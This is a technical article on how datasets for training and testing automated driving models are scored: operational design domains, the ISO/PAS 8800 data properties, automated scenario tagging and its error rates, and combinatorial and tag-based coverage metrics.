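# Quality Scoring of Datasets Used to Train and Validate Automated Driving Models

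## Driving datasets, operating conditions and the idea of a quality score

Quality scoring of driving datasets means computing numbers that measure how good a collection of traffic data is for training or testing an automated driving system. The data may be camera images with a box around every pedestrian, the tracks of all the cars on a stretch of motorway, or short episodes of traffic for replay in a simulator. Developers want these scores because an automated vehicle's behaviour increasingly comes from data rather than hand-written rules. If the data contain no night driving, developers have no good reason to expect the vehicle to cope at night.

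Approval authorities have an interest too. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation rests on a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Some of that evidence is test results, whose value depends on the traffic situations the testers chose.

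### What a driving model learns from

A driving model is either a learned part of an automated driving system or a single network that does the whole task. The parts usually have separate jobs. Perception turns sensor signals into a list of objects and lanes, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning picks the vehicle's path. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that the state of the art for camera-based perception is a deep neural network that learns from large sets of labelled images. Planners can learn from recordings of human drivers, where the right answer for each moment is what the driver did. End-to-end models turn camera images directly into control signals or a path.

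The design of a driving system affects which faults in its dataset matter. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2025) divide end-to-end systems into those that keep perception and planning as modules, those without explicit perception tasks, and those built on models trained on both images and language. A modular system still needs labelled boxes around pedestrians. A system without explicit perception tasks can learn mainly from the recorded path, so missing boxes harm it less than they harm a modular system, and recordings of bad driving harm it more.

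Whatever the model's architecture, developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set (also called the development set) to compare versions and choose settings during development. They keep the test set apart until the end and use it for the final estimate of performance. The word "validation" can confuse newcomers because safety engineers use it to mean showing that the finished system does its job safely, as in "scenario-based validation".

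### Scenarios, categories and tags

A drive is continuous and, unlike a set of images, has no natural unit to count, so engineers divide it into scenarios. A scenario is a short stretch of traffic described by the road, the surroundings, and the actions of the vehicle and other road users over time. In the formal definition that de Gelder and colleagues use, a scenario begins and ends with relevant events, such as a car starting to change lanes. Scenarios may overlap in time.

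No two scenarios are exactly alike, so engineers use tags to group them into scenario categories, such as "cut-in". A tag is a label for a single condition or feature, such as "rain" or "vehicle on the left". In TNO's method, a scenario belongs to a category if it has all of that category's tags. The tags form trees, so an analyst can define a category broadly with "driving forward" or narrowly with one of its branches, "decelerating", "keeping speed" or "accelerating". One scenario can belong to several categories.

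Two cut-ins with the same tags can differ greatly in difficulty, as an example with invented numbers shows. In both, the ego vehicle (the vehicle under study) is driving at 100 km/h on a motorway when a car from the next lane moves in front of it. In the first, the other car is doing 80 km/h and moves in 20 metres ahead. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so without braking the cars would touch after 3.6 seconds. If the ego vehicle starts to brake half a second after the cut-in, a gentle deceleration of about 0.9 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. In the second, the other car is doing 70 km/h and moves in 8 metres ahead. Without braking, the cars would touch after about one second, and with the same half-second delay the ego vehicle must brake at about 9 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. The first cut-in is routine and the second, on a wet road, would probably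 end in a crash, yet they count equally in a plain tally. An individual scenario is therefore defined by its category and the values of its parameters, here the two speeds and the gap.

A scenario database stores such descriptions, with their tags and parameters. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish databases of accidents, databases of ordinary driving, and collections to which experts add scenarios from their own knowledge. Where the scenarios come from limits what an analyst can compute. For example, an analyst cannot determine from accident records alone how many cut-ins end harmlessly.

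A test suite is the set of scenarios on which testers run a driving system, and they often derive it from a database. The system typically drives in simulation or on a track, and its actions change what happens next, whereas developers using a test set of labelled images compare the model's output with stored answers. The scenarios in a suite may never have occurred, because testers can sample or interpolate them. Testers may also simplify real situations, as in the emergency-braking tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, which usually involve one car and one collision partner even though the original situation may have involved several road users.

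### Why testers use scenarios beside driven mileage

Serious crashes are so rare that testing a vehicle by driving it requires a very long distance. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, to take a round number, a developer would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that an automated fleet does no worse. A substantial change to the software would cast doubt on whether the kilometres already driven still counted. De Gelder and colleagues call reliance on test drives alone "neither safe nor feasible".

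Scenario-based validation uses a smaller amount of driving to learn what happens on the road, and then tests the system on what the recordings contain. Engineers record traffic, tag it, extract scenarios, compute their parameters and estimate how often each kind occurs. From these statistics they generate test scenarios, run them (mostly in simulation) and combine the results. After approval, monitoring on the road can reveal scenarios that everyone missed. De Gelder and colleagues write the risk from one scenario category $C$ as

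$$\text{Risk}(C) = E[n_C]\int_{S \in C} p(I(S))\,R(S)\,p(S \mid S \in C)\,dS$$

The exposure, $E[n_C]$, is the expected number of scenarios of that category per hour of driving. $R(S)$ is 1 if the simulated system crashes in scenario $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $p(I(S))$ is the probability that the crash causes a given degree of harm. The last factor is the probability density of that version of the scenario within its category, so mild cut-ins count for more than violent ones if they are more common.

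Exposure and density both come from the dataset. If the recordings contain half as many cut-ins per hour as real roads do, the estimated risk from cut-ins will be half its true value, however good the simulator is. This is the simplest reason to score a dataset before trusting a test that depends on it.

Road driving is still needed because simulators are imperfect and nobody can list every scenario beforehand. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed UN technical regulation that combines virtual, track and real-world testing with monitoring after deployment.

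### The conditions a system is built for and those it meets

A dataset can be good or bad only for a particular place and purpose, which two terms help specify. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, light, traffic and speed conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions the system will actually encounter where its owner deploys it.

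A shuttle bus designed for dry and wet roads, including tunnels, at up to 60 km/h might go into service in a small town with no tunnels and ten days of snow a year. Rainy streets are in both the ODD and the TOD. Tunnels are only in the ODD, so the work done to handle them is of no use there. Snow is only in the TOD, and the design gives no assurance of safety in it. The TOD may also include things that no database contains, such as a carnival procession that fills the road every February. De Gelder and colleagues divide conditions in the same way, with a remaining area for those outside both domains. They treat the known and unknown gaps in the ODD as the areas that developers most need to shrink. They also observe that designers tend to base an ODD on what the system can handle rather than on what it will encounter, which makes such gaps likely.

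The standard ISO 34503 allows the two domains to overlap partly, or one to be broader than the other. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) remark that the TOD is often broader in practice. Their measure of how well a test suite matches reality covers only the intersection of the two domains. That is reasonable for judging a system within its design limits, but the shuttle's test suite could get a perfect score without a single snowy scenario. Snow has to be dealt with separately, for instance by keeping the shuttle in the depot.

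An ODD is also difficult to apply to a learned model because it is a description in words, while a camera network works on pixels. Image files contain no entry for "light rain, urban, dusk", so tags are used to link the images to the description. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes defining the ODD as a set of scenarios and mapping every data point to the scenarios it illustrates. An engineer can then check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution over scenarios is free of bias.

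### Dataset scores and model scores

A dataset score expresses the results of such checks as a number. It is computed from the dataset and describes the dataset's quality, but it is easy to confuse with the score a model gets on that dataset, which is what most published rankings show.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Richard Hawkins of the University of York (2025) separates requirements on the model from requirements on the dataset. His example follows a traffic sign detector from its safety requirements to its verification. The model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. Average precision is the usual accuracy measure for object detectors, and combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The dataset must contain an equal number of samples for each type of road sign,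 which an engineer can check before any model exists. Improving a dataset can lower a model's measured accuracy. For example, if the developers add foggy images to a test set that had none, the set becomes more complete, but the same detector will probably score lower on it.

Some measures of a dataset also depend on the systems tested on it. *OVPD* (2026) presents a dataset from OnSite, a Chinese driving competition, and describes its coverage, difficulty and ability to separate good entries from bad ones "rather than ranking individual methods". A scenario's difficulty is the average of the competing teams' results, and its ability to separate entries depends on how widely those results spread. If the teams were stronger, the same 15 scenarios would look easier, though the share of them with rain would be the same.

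Measures of a dataset's popularity show what researchers find useful, but they carry little information about whether the dataset suits a particular ODD. In a survey of research papers, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the two most used datasets were nuScenes, with 52 uses, and Waymo Open, with 19; highD, which contains drone footage of motorway traffic, had 3. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes an earlier "impact score" based on size, scenario types and citation counts, and notes that the score does not directly track size.

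### The dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800

Engineers now turn to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, December 2024), for a list of what "good" might mean. It extends two older standards to systems that use AI: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. It names nine safety properties of datasets. Most of the meanings below follow *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) by the SCSC, a British club of safety engineers. That guidance covers data of every kind, and ISO's wording may differ in detail. The meaning of independence follows Abbaspour and colleagues, and that of representativeness is ISO's definition as quoted by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. The failures listed are illustrations.

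| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The data have enough detail for their intended use | Boxes cut off the part of a sign that a branch hides |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | No night images for a system that will drive at night |
| Correctness / fidelity | The data match the real thing they stand for | Synthetic fog looks unlike fog in the vehicle's camera |
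| Independence | No information leaks between datasets through shared sources or collection methods | Neighbouring video frames sit in both the training and the test set |
| Integrity | The data are correct, true and unaltered | A file conversion shifts some of the labels |
| Representativeness | The distribution of the data matches the environment, without bias | A third of the images show rain in a region where rain is rare |
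| Temporality | The data are as up to date as the use requires | The recordings predate electric scooters |
| Traceability | Users can link the data back to their source | Nobody knows which camera took an image |
| Verifiability | Users can check the data and demonstrate their properties | Images lack weather tags, so nobody can count the rainy ones |

Traceability also has a wider sense. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) emphasises that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a two-way link between each safety requirement on the AI system and the matching requirements on the dataset. If a stop-sign detector has to work in fog, an engineer should be able to find the resulting requirement for foggy images, and to trace those images back to the reason they are needed.

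These properties still need measures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the standard requires a well-defined coverage of the operational domain but does not define the boundaries between conditions, such as how much water makes "heavy rain". Those boundaries must come from other standards or expert judgement. Completeness is usually measured as coverage, the share of listed conditions or combinations that appear in a dataset often enough, and the result depends heavily on the choice of list. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, including any impossible ones. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each combination for each class would require about 74,000 images, while the example's whole collection has about 52,000. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on tools for checking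 coverage, also describes exposing a system to every possible event as impractical.

### Why training data and test data need different things

Improving one property can also worsen another. Adding images of rare conditions makes a dataset more complete but less representative. Whether that is a fault depends on the dataset's purpose.

Training data is often more useful when it does not mirror real road conditions. A network trained on fifty thousand images that include a rare sign only five times has little chance of learning that sign, so Hawkins wants the development data deliberately balanced. In the example, the images come from German roads, but the vehicle will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, merge the scarce wildlife warnings into one class, discard surplus speed-limit signs, and add synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain.

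A test set is meant to show how a model will perform on the road, so over-representing a rare condition in it gives misleading results unless testers correct for it. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of stop signs in clear air and 20 percent in fog, and that vehicles meet 1 percent of their stop signs in fog. The detector will miss about 1.2 percent of stop signs on the road, but 10.5 percent on a test set that is half fog. Testers can convert one figure into the other by weighting the two conditions, but only if they know the share of fog both in the test set and on the road. Without those shares, the 10.5 percent has no clear meaning for safety.

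A test set need not be a plain random sample of traffic. A thousand randomly sampled images would contain about ten with fog, far too few to measure a miss rate of 20 percent. Hawkins says that verification data should not be balanced the way development data are, but the verification set in the example includes extra images at the extremes of each condition and of combinations that experts consider hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The example's safety requirements, however, start from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving. Converting results on the enriched set to a rate per mile requires knowing how common each condition is in the TOD.

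Test data also needs to be kept separate from the data used in development. Hawkins has people outside the development team build the verification set. Abbaspour and colleagues list common ways this separation fails: developers put successive frames of one video into different sets, or collect everything in the same streets and weather. They cite work on online mapping (drawing a road map from live sensor data) which found that the training, validation and test sets of the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 overlap in location. When the researchers divided the data by location instead, the models' performance dropped significantly.

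Developers often divide a collection so that the training and test sets contain each label and condition in the same proportions, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as stratified sampling. This prevents problems such as a test set without cyclists. But if the collection over-represents rare events for the sake of training, the test set will too, and it will not reflect how often those events occur on the road.

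### From a recording to behaviour on the road

Several steps link dataset scores to an argument about safety. Engineers record traffic, and they or their software tag the recordings. From the tags and parameters they compute separate measures of coverage, representativeness, rarity or label quality, which they may merge into one score. Developers then use the data to train or test a model, and a vehicle with that model eventually drives among other people.

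Errors early in this chain carry into later steps. If a tagging program overlooks half the cut-ins, every count that uses the tag is wrong, but the combined score can still look respectable. A person can check the early steps directly by watching the video and counting. Checking the step from score to trained model requires an experiment in which developers train models on datasets with different scores and compare the results. Rabe's proposal is at this stage, and a planned next step is to apply it to the public datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes and measure how the models perform after the data have been reduced to fit the ODD. The last step, from a model's test results to its behaviour in traffic, is the hardest to check because researchers, like test drivers, rarely encounter the crashes that would provide the evidence.

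## Turning recordings into countable scenarios

Every count of scenarios depends on tags, which people can add by watching the video. According to *SCOUT*, a paper from Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, a human annotator takes 10 to 15 minutes to tag one scene of roughly ten seconds. At that rate, tagging the paper's 90,000 scenes would take at least 15,000 hours, so developers leave most tagging to software.

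### Rules applied to trajectories

The oldest kind of tagging software applies hand-written rules to the tracks of vehicles and pedestrians. A perception system or simulator supplies the input, which consists of a map with lanes and the type, position and speed of every object at each moment. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) first cut this data into segments, each covering one junction or one stretch of road between junctions. They then write each feature to be detected as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating that something is true at some moment or at every moment.

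Their rule for a lane change of vehicle $v$ is

$$\text{changedLane}(v) := \;\downarrow_{l}^{v.\text{lane}}\big(\Diamond\,(l \neq v.\text{lane})\big)$$

The arrow stores the vehicle's lane at the start of the segment under the name $l$. The diamond means "at some moment from now on". The formula is therefore true if the vehicle is later in a different lane from the one it started in. If the vehicle is in lanes 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 over a segment of five snapshots, the stored value is 2, the fourth snapshot differs from it, and the segment gets the tag. A segment in which the vehicle moves out and back (2, 1, 1, 2, 2) also gets one tag, although the vehicle changed lanes twice.

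The sequence 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 also gets the tag, even if the single 1 is a sensor glitch. Schallau and colleagues use the logic's operator "in at least a given share of the snapshots" for features that should hold most of the time. For example, they count a vehicle as driving through a junction if its road is a junction in at least 80 percent of the snapshots. Requiring a different lane in at least 40 percent of the snapshots would reject the glitch and keep the real change, but it would miss a vehicle that changed lanes in the last snapshot.

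The features form a tree because some make sense only where others hold. For example, software checks for overtaking only if the road has several lanes. Each node has a rule for how many of its branches can apply at once, and an analyst can use these rules to calculate how many scenario classes the tree allows. If exactly one branch must apply, as with types of weather, the analyst adds the numbers of classes under the branches. If all must apply, the analyst multiplies them. If any selection can apply, including none, the analyst adds one to each branch's number before multiplying, so four independent yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes. The software assigns each segment to one class, and the dataset becomes a table of classes with the number of segments in each.

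Schallau and colleagues tried this on 100 five-minute runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. That gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving, which one core of a laptop processor classified in about two hours. The full tree allowed about 5,000 classes, and 26 percent of them occurred. With a tree restricted to roads, signs and the related manoeuvres, every class had occurred after 12,233 segments.

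No segment was tagged with both "overtaking" and "lane change", and the count alone cannot show why. The simulator's autopilot may never have changed lanes to overtake, the cuts between segments may have separated the two events, or one of the rules may be too narrow. Schallau and colleagues wrote test cases for each rule and inspected rendered videos, but did not compare the tags with segments that people had already labelled. The simulator also supplied perfect positions for every object.

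In a later experiment with physical vehicles, *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schallau, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) classified about eight minutes of driving by three 40-centimetre model cars on an indoor-scale track. Linking the scenarios to checks of the cars' behaviour revealed a previously unknown bug in the control software. But a motion-capture system measured the cars' positions, so the rules still had far better data than a road vehicle's sensors provide.

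On real roads, engineers need a different lane-change rule because the vehicle often has no exact map position. De Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, use the distances to the left and right lane lines, which a camera estimates. When a car crosses the line on its left, that line becomes the one on its right, and both measured distances jump by about a lane's width. The rule detects the jump, then searches backwards and forwards for the moments when the sideways movement began and ended. In one recording, glare under a flyover hid the lines during a lane change, so the software compares the last distances before the gap with the first ones after it. Other vehicles get no tags while they are out of the sensors' view. To find whole scenarios, the software searches for combinations of tags.

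*Evaluating the Quality of Lane Change Event Detection* (Geurts, Hogema and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar rule on about eight and a half hours of Dutch driving in which people had marked the lane changes on video. The rule was tuned on an hour of dry daytime motorway driving, where it found every lane change. It also worked on motorways in rain and at night. On trunk roads it did significantly worse in all light and weather conditions, because the camera's lane-line signals were poorer there. The test was also lenient about timing, counting a detection as correct if it fell within seven seconds of the human mark, while earlier studies had allowed one to five. If an analyst used this rule to compare lane changes per hour on the two kinds of road, part of the measured difference would come from the quality of the camera's signals.

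### Vision-language models with a fixed list of attributes

Rules on trajectories cannot tag fog or a wet road, since neither has a trajectory. In *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026) ran the same rules on two public datasets, nuPlan and nuScenes, and gave the results to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. The model's accuracy on questions about traffic lights rose from 53.2 to 71.5 percent. Its accuracy on weather and lighting stayed at about 89 percent, because no rule covered them.

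To tag images, engineers give the model an image and a form to fill in. *A Graph-Based Metric on Dataset Diversity and Redundancy Evaluation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a form made by running a model on 1,000 varied images from the Waymo dataset and having experts clean up the attributes it produced. The form has 28 fields and more than 350 permitted values. It covers the surroundings, the road, the behaviour of road users and the state of the sensors, and includes a severity score for how dangerous the moment looks. For each new image, the model fills in the form using only permitted values and flags anything the list lacks, such as a dog. A person then corrects mistakes. The forms are an input to the S-Score, a combined measure of redundancy.

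He and colleagues compared two models with a human annotator on 500 random frames. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned tags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get the tag). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on every group of attributes. It was weakest on direction and the ego vehicle's motion, which is unsurprising because it received single images in shuffled order. The much smaller Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.99 on time of day but 0.74 on weather, 0.67 on vehicles and 0.40 on severity. Because people checked and corrected all the output, He and colleagues treat the final tags as practically free of noise and do not test how wrong tags would affect their score. A developer who skips the human check cannot make the same assumption.

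Both models date from 2024 and are old by late 2026. He and colleagues report that a "sanity check" on several models from 2025 and later gave results similar to GPT-4o's, without figures. A newer measurement comes from Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*. They used 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset from northern Europe with a weather label for each frame, taking 100 frames for each combination of weather and time of day. The share that Qwen3-VL-8B tagged correctly was:

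| Weather in the dataset's label | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

Any answer of "fog" counted as correct for both kinds of fog, so confusion between the two can't explain the low figures for light fog. Two other models did no better on light fog at night, with 4 and 5 percent. The first model also tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow. In 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that it may have applied "snow" to snow on the ground, while in the dataset the word refers to snow in the air. Defining the word in the instructions might remove many of these errors.

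These results are much worse than GPT-4o's 0.95 for weather, but the two tests are not comparable. A random sample of driving contains mostly easy frames, while half of Yoo and colleagues' frames show fog and half were taken at night. Their models are also small, with 2 or 8 billion parameters. That makes them practical to run on very large collections, but the results are weak evidence of how the largest models of late 2026 perform.

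Many tags describe events, and a single image is not enough to identify them. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports that the best model answered 57 percent of questions about driving sequences correctly, against 62.5 percent for people. The best human result was 65 percent with animations and 56 percent with similar material shown as a collage, so human answers are not a very reliable standard either. Some developers use only one frame. For *M4World* (2026), a system that generates driving video, Qwen3-VL tagged the weather and time of day from the first frame of each clip. If a clip begins in a tunnel or a minute before a shower, the tag may be wrong for the rest of the clip.

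### SCOUT: a small model trained on a large one's tags

Running a large model over every scene takes a lot of computation, and the vehicle's own computer has already processed the same images. SCOUT reuses that work by taking the perception system's latent features as input. These are the intermediate lists of numbers that the system's networks compute when detecting objects. For each type of conflict, SCOUT outputs a yes or no.

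The conflict types come from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, whose taxonomy has 95 of them, such as a rear-end conflict or a vehicle turning across another's path. The experiments cover only 68, leaving out conflicts that involve a single vehicle and a miscellaneous group. (The paper's own breakdown by group adds up to 96 and 75.)

SCOUT's training data came from the recordings of Nuro's fleet, which software cut into 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds around interesting events, such as hard braking. A largely automatic annotation tool, designed by experts, labelled 10,000 of the scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to fine-tune Gemma-3-12B, a vision-language model from Google, on a handful of key frames per scene. The fine-tuned model labelled the other 80,000 scenes, and the researchers trained SCOUT on 56,000 of them to reproduce those labels from the latent features.

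On the 2,000 scenes held back from the first batch, the large model reached an average F1 of 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. SCOUT did worst on conflicts with turning vehicles, where it missed more than a quarter of them (recall 0.72). The large model needed 69.4 seconds and 42.7 gigabytes of graphics memory per scene, while SCOUT needed 7.3 seconds and 1.6 gigabytes. Processing 90,000 scenes on one graphics card would take the large model about 72 days and SCOUT less than eight.

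The accuracy figures are less reliable than they look. The paper describes the labels on the 2,000 test scenes as human, but most of them came from the automatic tool, so an F1 of 0.80 mostly measures agreement with another program. It is also puzzling that the large model matched every label in 76.2 percent of scenes but only 84.5 percent of individual labels. If the second figure covers all 68 labels, the remaining scenes would average about 44 wrong labels each, which is hard to believe of a model this accurate elsewhere.

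SCOUT's dependence on the perception system is a more basic weakness. If that system's networks fail to detect a motorcyclist, the latent features may contain no information about the rider, and SCOUT is likely to miss the conflict too. Developers most need to find these scenes. A new version of the perception software would also change the features, so SCOUT would probably need retraining.

In March 2026 Nuro described filling such gaps in its coverage with synthetic scenes. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows one that software generated from a written description. The method depends on accurate tags, because engineers will not order a scene for a gap that false tags have hidden.

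### How tagging errors distort a score

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 scenes, all of them dry, and the tagger wrongly marks 1 percent as "snow". The dataset then appears to hold 100 snow scenes, although it has none, and would pass a developer's target of 50.

More generally, let $N$ be the number of scenes, $S$ the number with real snow, $r$ the tagger's recall and $f$ the share of snowless scenes it wrongly marks as snow. The expected number of snow tags is

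$$T = rS + f(N - S)$$

If 20 of the 10,000 scenes are real snow scenes, and the tagger has a recall of 0.9 and the same 1 percent error rate, $T$ is about 118, of which only 18 are real. Although the tagger is right on about 99 percent of all scenes, 85 percent of its snow tags are wrong. The share of wrong tags rises as the condition gets rarer, and rare conditions are often the ones people want to count.

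An analyst who knows $r$ and $f$ can solve the equation for $S$, but the answer is very sensitive to $f$. With 118 tags, assuming $f$ is 0.9 percent gives 31 real snow scenes, while assuming 1.1 percent gives 9. A check on 500 frames is too small to estimate $f$ precisely enough. Even if the tagger made no false snow tags on 500 dry frames, $f$ could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which means up to 60 false snow scenes in 10,000. For a rare tag, it takes less work to have a person look at all 118 scenes that carry it and delete the false ones.

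Missed tags make the count too low. With a recall of 9 percent, as for light fog at night in Yoo and colleagues' test, the software would find only 9 of 100 real scenes, and the developer might pay to record conditions already in the archive. The software misses more scenarios when a category requires several tags, because it must find all of them. If a category needs four tags and the software finds each with a recall of 90 percent, independently of the others, it finds only 66 percent of the scenarios. Checking the tagged scenes does not reveal these errors. In the snow example, the two missed scenes are among the 9,882 without a snow tag, and a person would have to look at most of those to find both.

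## Scoring coverage of the operational design domain

Once a dataset has tags, an analyst can calculate what share of the conditions listed in the ODD it contains. The simplest method scores each type of condition separately. If the ODD lists five kinds of weather and the dataset contains four, its weather coverage is 80 percent. This method can miss a serious gap, because a dataset may include plenty of rain and plenty of night driving but no rain at night, when headlights glare on the wet road.

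### Pairs of conditions instead of full combinations

Nobody can collect every combination of driving conditions. Ten factors with five values each make $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Recording each one once in a ten-second scene would take about three years of continuous driving. The same factors have only 1,125 pairs of values, because there are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 ways to choose a value for each. Each scene contains 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover all 1,125.

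Software testers have long used this shortcut, which they call combinatorial testing. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the matching score for a dataset $D$, the $t$-way combinatorial coverage, as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of values from $t$ different factors, $D^t$ is the set of those that occur in the dataset, and the bars denote the size of a set. With $t = 1$ the score measures coverage of single conditions, and with $t = 2$ it measures coverage of pairs (pairwise coverage). Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as falling rain inside a tunnel, which must be removed before scoring.

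Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, give a small example. The weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the road surface is stone, mud or tarmac, and the road is straight or curvy. That makes 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and curvature, and 6 of surface and curvature, 21 in all. Two scenes with nothing in common cover 6 of them, and a third with as many new pairs as possible raises the figure to 9:

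| Scene | New pairs | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, stone, straight | 3 | 3/21 = 14% |
| Rainy, tarmac, curvy | 3 | 6/21 = 29% |
| Cloudy, mud, curvy | 3 | 9/21 = 43% |

A sunny, curvy stone road as the third scene would have added only two new pairs, because the first scene already has sun on stone. Nine scenes can cover all 21 pairs, while covering every full combination takes 18 scenes.

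The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, prove that the data needed for full combinations grow exponentially with the number of conditions, whereas the data needed for pairs or triples grow only polynomially. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3.49 billion full combinations and 1,710 pairs. They have 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260, but 1,140 choices of three conditions with 27 combinations each make 30,780.)

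In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch applied the method to images of a child crossing the road at an intersection. They described the scene with ten factors, including time of day, fog, the state of the road and the contrast between the pedestrian and the background. The factors' values can be combined in 11,520 ways. A rule that wet and icy roads always reflect light removes 2,304 of these combinations but only 2 of the 323 pairs of values. The free program PICT covered the remaining 321 pairs with 21 test scenes, and all triples with 73.

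The team already had eight simulated scenarios, which covered 175 pairs, or 54.5 percent. Starting from those eight, the team used the program to generate 15 more to cover the missing pairs. The team also drew sets of scenes at random. On average, sets of 21 missed about 28 pairs and sets of 50 missed about 3. Sets of 100 usually missed none.

Real driving is a much less efficient source of combinations than those random draws, which picked each value of a factor equally often. Suppose 1 percent of recorded scenes have ice, 2 percent have fog, and the two are independent. Only one scene in 5,000 has both, and a developer would have to record about 15,000 scenes for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Developers who want scenes with both will usually have to search for them or simulate them.

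The argument for testing combinations of no more than two factors comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical programs in which many errors arose from one factor or from two acting together. A programmer's mistake in handling fog at night will usually show up every time the program encounters those conditions, but a neural network may detect one pedestrian in fog at night and miss the next. Cody and colleagues therefore warn that testing a combination once may not be enough.

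### Minimum counts

One remedy is to require several examples of each combination. In Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka's scheme, experts give each value a weight, and the number of examples required for a combination is, by default, the product of its weights. If rain and pedestrians each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of pedestrians in rain. Experts can require more data on conditions they consider important by giving them higher weights.

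For scenario databases, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose a tag-based measure with one minimum count for everything:

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{Tag}}(n) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\min(N_{ij},\,n)}{n\,p\,q}$$

There are $p$ tags and $q$ scenario categories, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of scenarios in category $j$ that have tag $i$. The minimum count for each pair of tag and category is $n$. Each pair scores at most $n$ points, so a surplus in one pair cannot make up for a shortage in another.

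Suppose a database has 50 cut-ins in rain, 4 overtaking manoeuvres in rain, 10 cut-ins at night and no overtaking at night. With $n = 10$, the four cells get 10, 4, 10 and 0 points, and the score is 24/40 = 0.6. Lowering $n$ to 1 raises the score to 0.75, and raising $n$ to 50 lowers it to 0.32. A database with 6 scenarios in each of the four cells would also score 0.6 with $n = 10$, but it has too few scenarios in every cell rather than a gap in one.

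The formula combines each tag with a category but never two tags with each other. A database can score 1 if it contains cut-ins in rain and cut-ins at night but no cut-ins on a rainy night. Pairwise coverage would reveal that gap if rain, darkness and the type of manoeuvre were separate factors.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave 109,986 recordings, and assumed that it could detect others up to 100 metres away. Software found about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories, from following a car at steady speed (102,308) to merging between two vehicles (819). The 18 tags describe the surrounding vehicles' type (car or truck), position and relative speed, and whether they are accelerating or changing lanes.

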